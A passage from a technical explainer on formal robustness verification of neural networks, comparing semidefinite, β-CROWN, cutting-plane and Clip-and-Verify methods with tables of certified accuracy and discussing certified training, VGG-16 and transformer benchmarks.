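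The linear program's result came within two percentage points of the attack's on the first network, but it verified only two of 500 images on the second. Adversarial training had not shrunk the triangles around unstable neurons, and the errors from these triangles add up in a network with about 10,000 activations.

The semidefinite relaxation was already known to be tighter, but standard solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of activations. Dathathri and colleagues put the requirement at about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. Their method avoids this requirement in four steps.

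1. It writes each ReLU as three constraints: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) ≤ 0. If z = 2, the last two leave only y = 2. If z = −1, the first and last leave only y = 0. A further quadratic constraint keeps each activation between its computed bounds.
2. It multiplies every constraint by a non-negative number, called a multiplier, and adds the results to the rival's score minus the correct score. The signs are such that these terms are never negative for values the network can really produce. The maximum of the whole sum is therefore an upper bound on how far the rival can get ahead, and if it is negative, the rival never wins.
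3. The sum is a quadratic function of the activations, and its exact maximum is hard to find. But if the method rescales all n activations to lie between −1 and 1, their squares add up to at most n. A quadratic term xᵀHx is then at most n times the largest eigenvalue of H, provided that eigenvalue is positive. One extra coordinate takes care of the linear terms.
4. It adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps to lower the bound. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the method can stop at any time.

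The matrix H would be too large to handle comfortably at every step, but the method only needs to multiply it by vectors, which takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of activations. An exact eigenvalue computation at the end makes the final bound trustworthy and takes about five minutes.

A query on one of the convolutional networks could take three hours on a graphics processor. The bounds were also looser for larger networks. In the last row of the table, the gap between the bound and the attack result is 31 points.

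Part of the reason for the linear program's poor results was probably avoidable. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports results for plain CROWN, with no branching, on the first 200 test images. CROWN verified 23.5% of them for the mixed CIFAR-10 network and 21.5% for the larger adversarial one, in about half a second per image. A linear program over the triangles cannot verify fewer images than CROWN if both start from the same bounds on the hidden neurons, so the 2020 baseline presumably started from looser bounds. On the MNIST network trained for a radius of 0.3, however, CROWN verified only 1%.

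### Four ways to make branching cheaper

The verifiers that overtook the semidefinite method went back to linear relaxations and made up for the looseness of these relaxations by branching very fast. The main difficulty in *Beta-CROWN* was using the information from a split without calling a slow linear-program solver.

Suppose the verifier has split on the unstable toy neuron and is working on the case where it is active, so z = 10·x₁ − 10·x₂ + 0.5 is at least 0. The goal is a lower bound on x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. Over the full box, with both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the minimum is −0.1. Because z is at least 0 in this case, subtracting β·z for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression. With β = 0.1 the inputs cancel, leaving 0.05, which is a valid and much better bound. β-CROWN attaches one such multiplier to every split neuron and tunes them all by gradient steps on a graphics processor, with many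 subproblems in one batch.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to the relaxation. These are extra linear inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some of the relaxation's spurious solutions violate. A mixed-integer solver searches for them on the CPU while branching continues on the GPU. The cuts can link neurons across several layers, which the triangle relaxation never does, but on large networks the solver may not return any before time runs out.

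*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) derives cuts from the search itself. If the verifier has completed a proof for the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any counterexample must have at least one of them active. In the binary variables of the mixed-integer encoding, this gives the cut a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1. This cut doesn't help the same search, because every remaining subproblem already satisfies it. The paper's method, BICCOS, therefore tries to repeat the proof with fewer splits. If the proof still works without the split on neuron 3, the cut becomes a₁ ≥ 1, which removes every case with neuron 1 inactive. BICCOS also starts several shallow searches with different splits, since a cut found in one can help in the others.

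The newest of the four, *Clip-and-Verify*, uses splits to shrink the input region. In the toy neuron's inactive case, x₁ must be at least 0.05 below x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.6, x₁ is at most 0.55, and by the same reasoning x₂ is at least 0.45. The verifier can then use stored linear formulas to recompute its bounds on the hidden neurons over this smaller box. In one example, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full new pass would take 10 seconds.

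### The same weights, five years later

The next table gives the share of images each method proved robust, with the mean time per proved image in brackets. All the figures except those in the CROWN column come from *Clip-and-Verify*, which reran the older methods alongside the new one. Every method was tested on the same 200 images per network. The last column gives the share of images that survived an attack, so no verifier can exceed it. "Small" networks have about 200,000 parameters and "large" ones about 2 million. The MNIST radius is 0.3 and the CIFAR-10 radius 2/255.

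| Network | CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, adversarial | 1.0% | 71.0% (4.3 s) | 71.5% (6.6 s) | 76.0% (6.9 s) | 76.0% (6.4 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial | 35.5% | 45.5% (5.3 s) | 48.5% (4.8 s) | 48.5% (3.9 s) | 48.5% (3.1 s) | 50.0% |
| same, doubled training radius | 41.5% | 46.5% (1.3 s) | 48.5% (2.6 s) | 48.5% (1.6 s) | 48.5% (1.3 s) | 49.5% |
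| CIFAR-10, small, mixed | 23.5% | 42.0% (4.0 s) | 47.5% (10.5 s) | 48.0% (9.0 s) | 48.0% (7.5 s) | 53.0% |
| same, doubled training radius | 38.0% | 51.0% (1.1 s) | 55.0% (5.9 s) | 56.0% (9.2 s) | 56.5% (5.1 s) | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large, adversarial | 21.5% | 47.0% (8.3 s) | 49.5% (12.2 s) | 51.0% (10.8 s) | 51.5% (7.7 s) | 65.0% |
| same, doubled training radius | 43.5% | 55.0% (2.9 s) | 58.5% (7.0 s) | 59.5% (4.7 s) | 60.5% (5.6 s) | 63.5% |

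On the MNIST network, plain CROWN left 151 of the 200 images with neither a proof nor a counterexample, while the newest verifier left one. Across the six CIFAR-10 networks, the average gap between proofs and the upper limit fell from 22.5 points with CROWN to 8.6 with β-CROWN and 4.2 with Clip-and-Verify. At least four fifths of the original gap therefore came from weak verification rather than fragile networks. The exact share is unknown because the attack may have missed counterexamples for some of the images still undecided.

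The semidefinite method isn't in the table because Dathathri and colleagues used different test images. They report 43.4% for the MNIST network, much worse than the result from a looser relaxation with a very fast search. Their relaxation is tight, but the method does no search. According to *Beta-CROWN*, running it on all 200 images would have taken about 5,400 hours on a graphics processor.

Zhou and colleagues report 54.5% for BICCOS on the large adversarial network and credit the parallel shallow searches for much of the gain. Their figure is three points above the best one in the later comparison, though the later runs may have used other settings. Even at 54.5%, 21 of the 200 images remain undecided.

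Size may also make verification harder. That network had the same kind of training as the small adversarial network, but its remaining gap is 13.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the small one. The verifier proved almost nothing on the adversarially trained network in De Palma's comparison, which fits the same trend.

At this scale, methods developed on verifier-friendly networks also help with networks that were not trained for verification. *Clip-and-Verify* also reports results on the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet queries, whose networks were trained with the CROWN bound (probably, in the case of TinyImageNet). Going from β-CROWN to the newest combination raised the share of queries proved from 59.5% to 65.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 67.5% to 72.0% on TinyImageNet. On the six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the average rose by a similar amount, from 47.8% to 52.3%. The new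 methods closed about half of the remaining gap on those six networks, compared with a quarter on CIFAR-100 and two fifths on TinyImageNet.

But the networks in those two benchmarks have between 14 and 32 million parameters, and the verifier produced these proofs after the proposers had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. Certified training seems to let verifiers handle much larger networks.

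### Natural training and small regions

Results on naturally trained networks are scarcer and weaker. The naturally trained network in Dathathri and colleagues' table has only 200 ReLUs. At a radius of 0.05, the semidefinite method verified 28.0% of images, against 6.0% for a mixed-integer verifier in earlier work. Both are well short of the 46.6% that survived the attack. *Beta-CROWN* includes four fully connected MNIST networks, none with more than about 1,600 neurons, that probably had natural training too. β-CROWN verified between 62.0% and 77.4% of the images, in roughly 100 seconds each, and left 13 to 20 percentage points undecided. Plain CROWN had verified 16% to 29%. Branching clearly helps on such networks, but even though they are tiny, it leaves a wider gap than on most of the adversarially trained ones.

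Dathathri and colleagues also verified the decoder of a variational autoencoder, an image generator trained on MNIST. The autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. They tried to prove that the rebuilt image stays close to the original when the numbers change a little. "Close" meant a squared distance below 40.97, the median distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. The radius at which their method could prove this for half of the test images was about 50 times as large as with interval arithmetic. The paper mentions no robust training for the decoder, which has about 10,000 activations.

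The largest ordinary network in the verification competition is VGG-16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues describe queries that range from changing one randomly chosen pixel to changing all of them, and their description mentions no robust training. VGG-16 is seventy times the size of the large CIFAR-10 networks, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a query is to verify, because only unstable neurons need splitting and a small input region can leave very few of them.

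The first layer of VGG-16 applies 64 filters at 224 × 224 positions, which gives about 3.2 million neurons. Each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels, so a single pixel can affect only nine positions, or 576 neurons. All the others have the same value throughout the region, so they are stable whatever their weights. In the second layer the affected patch grows to 5 × 5 positions, or 1,600 neurons, and it keeps growing until, near the output, every neuron can change. By then the effect of one pixel may be small compared with the neurons' values.

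When all pixels can change, the radius must be small to keep the number of unstable neurons low. A first-layer neuron is unstable only if the perturbation can move its value past zero. The perturbation can move the value by at most ε times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights, so halving ε halves this distance and roughly halves the number of unstable neurons in the layer. Limiting how many inputs can change also helps. With a radius of 0.04 on both inputs, the toy neuron ranges over [−0.3, 1.3] and is unstable, but if only one input can change, its range is [0.1, 0.9] and it is stable. In deeper layers, the reduction in unstable neurons is less predictable because each unstable neuron loosens the bounds on later layers.

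The benchmark's description gives no radii, so we can't compare a proof on VGG-16 with one on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A proof on VGG-16 does show that a verifier can load and process a network of that size, which is a real engineering problem.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are also difficult to verify exactly. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the verifier can represent it exactly after one split. Attention multiplies activations together and passes them through exponentials. These operations stay curved however often the verifier splits their range, so each split tightens the relaxation but never makes it exact. *Beta-CROWN* notes that completeness is hard to guarantee for such activation functions, so a verifier that is exact on ReLU networks may lose that guarantee on a transformer.

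The competition's two vision transformers, both adversarially trained, are very small. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads each, and they classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proposers also replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, following earlier work on verifying transformers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved for 123 of 200 images that changing every colour value by up to one brightness step in 255 cannot change the predicted class. Newer methods have improved results only modestly here. In *Clip-and-Verify*, the share proved on an earlier version of the benchmark rose from 59% to 61%, while the mean time for a proof fell from 22 to 11 seconds.

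In safeNLP, the main competition benchmark for language, the network to be verified is a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier uses to decide, for instance, whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. A proof means that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box around one sentence's variants, which include typing errors, changed words and new phrasings.

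This guarantee is useful for a filter placed in front of a chatbot, but it doesn't cover phrasings of the question whose representations lie outside the box, or the chatbot's replies. Researchers have started trying to verify the language models themselves. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on ZonoGPT, which works towards an outer approximation for large GPT models.

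One of the competition's benchmarks also reflects Dathathri and colleagues' third reason for verifying networks that were not trained for it. A generative network produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit and feeds them to a classifier, and the verifier has to analyze both networks together. The input region is a small ball in the generator's input space. Proving the property shows that the classifier handles every image the generator can produce from that ball. How informative this is depends on how realistic those images are.

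### Change the network or improve the verifier

Xiao and colleagues argued for co-design, in which developers choose the training method with the verifier in mind. Dathathri and colleagues wanted verifiers that work on whatever network a developer already has. The seven networks allow a direct test of the two ideas, because doubling the radius in adversarial training makes a network easier to verify at the original radius. Dathathri and colleagues noticed this, and also that it lowers accuracy. The next table follows two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The test images differ between columns, so the useful comparison is within each pair.

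| Network | Training radius | Accuracy, unperturbed | Linear program, 2020 | Semidefinite, 2020 | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, adversarial | 2.2/255 | 68.7% | 5.8% | 39.6% | 48.5% |
| Small, adversarial | 4.4/255 | 56.4% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Large, adversarial | 2.2/255 | 80.3% | 2.2% | 32.8% | 51.5% |
| Large, adversarial | 4.4/255 | 72.0% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 60.5% |

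For the small pair, a developer who relied on the linear program in 2020 had a strong case for the larger training radius, which lowered accuracy by 12 points but produced almost seven times as many proofs. Five years later, the two networks have the same share of proofs, and the larger radius's only remaining advantage is a shorter solve time, 1.3 seconds instead of 3.1. A developer can replace a weak verifier after training, but doing so does not recover the accuracy lost to the larger radius.

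The opposite is true of the large pair. The share of images proved robust is still nine points higher for the network with the larger training radius, even though slightly fewer of its images survive the attack. Better verifiers have not yet closed this gap at 2 million parameters, and nobody knows how long that would take. Any exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Beta-CROWN* stated in 2021 that verifiers based on branch and bound were limited to models far smaller than those used on ImageNet, and the VGG-16 queries avoid this limit only where the region is small.

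Training on computed bounds achieves more than a larger radius, and on bigger networks it can yield many proofs where there would otherwise be almost none. In De Palma's comparison, it lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 6.7 points and raised certified accuracy from 1.2% to 64.4%. A fair objection is that this network is verifiable only for the kind of change it was trained on. In the 2019 mixed-integer study, the number of stable neurons fell abruptly just above the training radius, and SABR and TAPS networks did badly on queries that change a few pixels completely. A developer who learns of a new requirement after training would have to train again. But an unmodified network currently offers little to an organisation that needs a proof about a network of useful size and knows in advance what the proof should cover.

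The choice is also less stark than it was in 2018, because training doesn't have to tighten the bounds as much when the verifier is stronger. Pure interval training has to make the bounds tight enough to prove everything by themselves. MTL-IBP is followed by branch and bound, so it needs only a very small weight on the interval loss at 2/255. Each improvement in branching should allow a slightly smaller weight, and so a more accurate network, for the same number of proofs.
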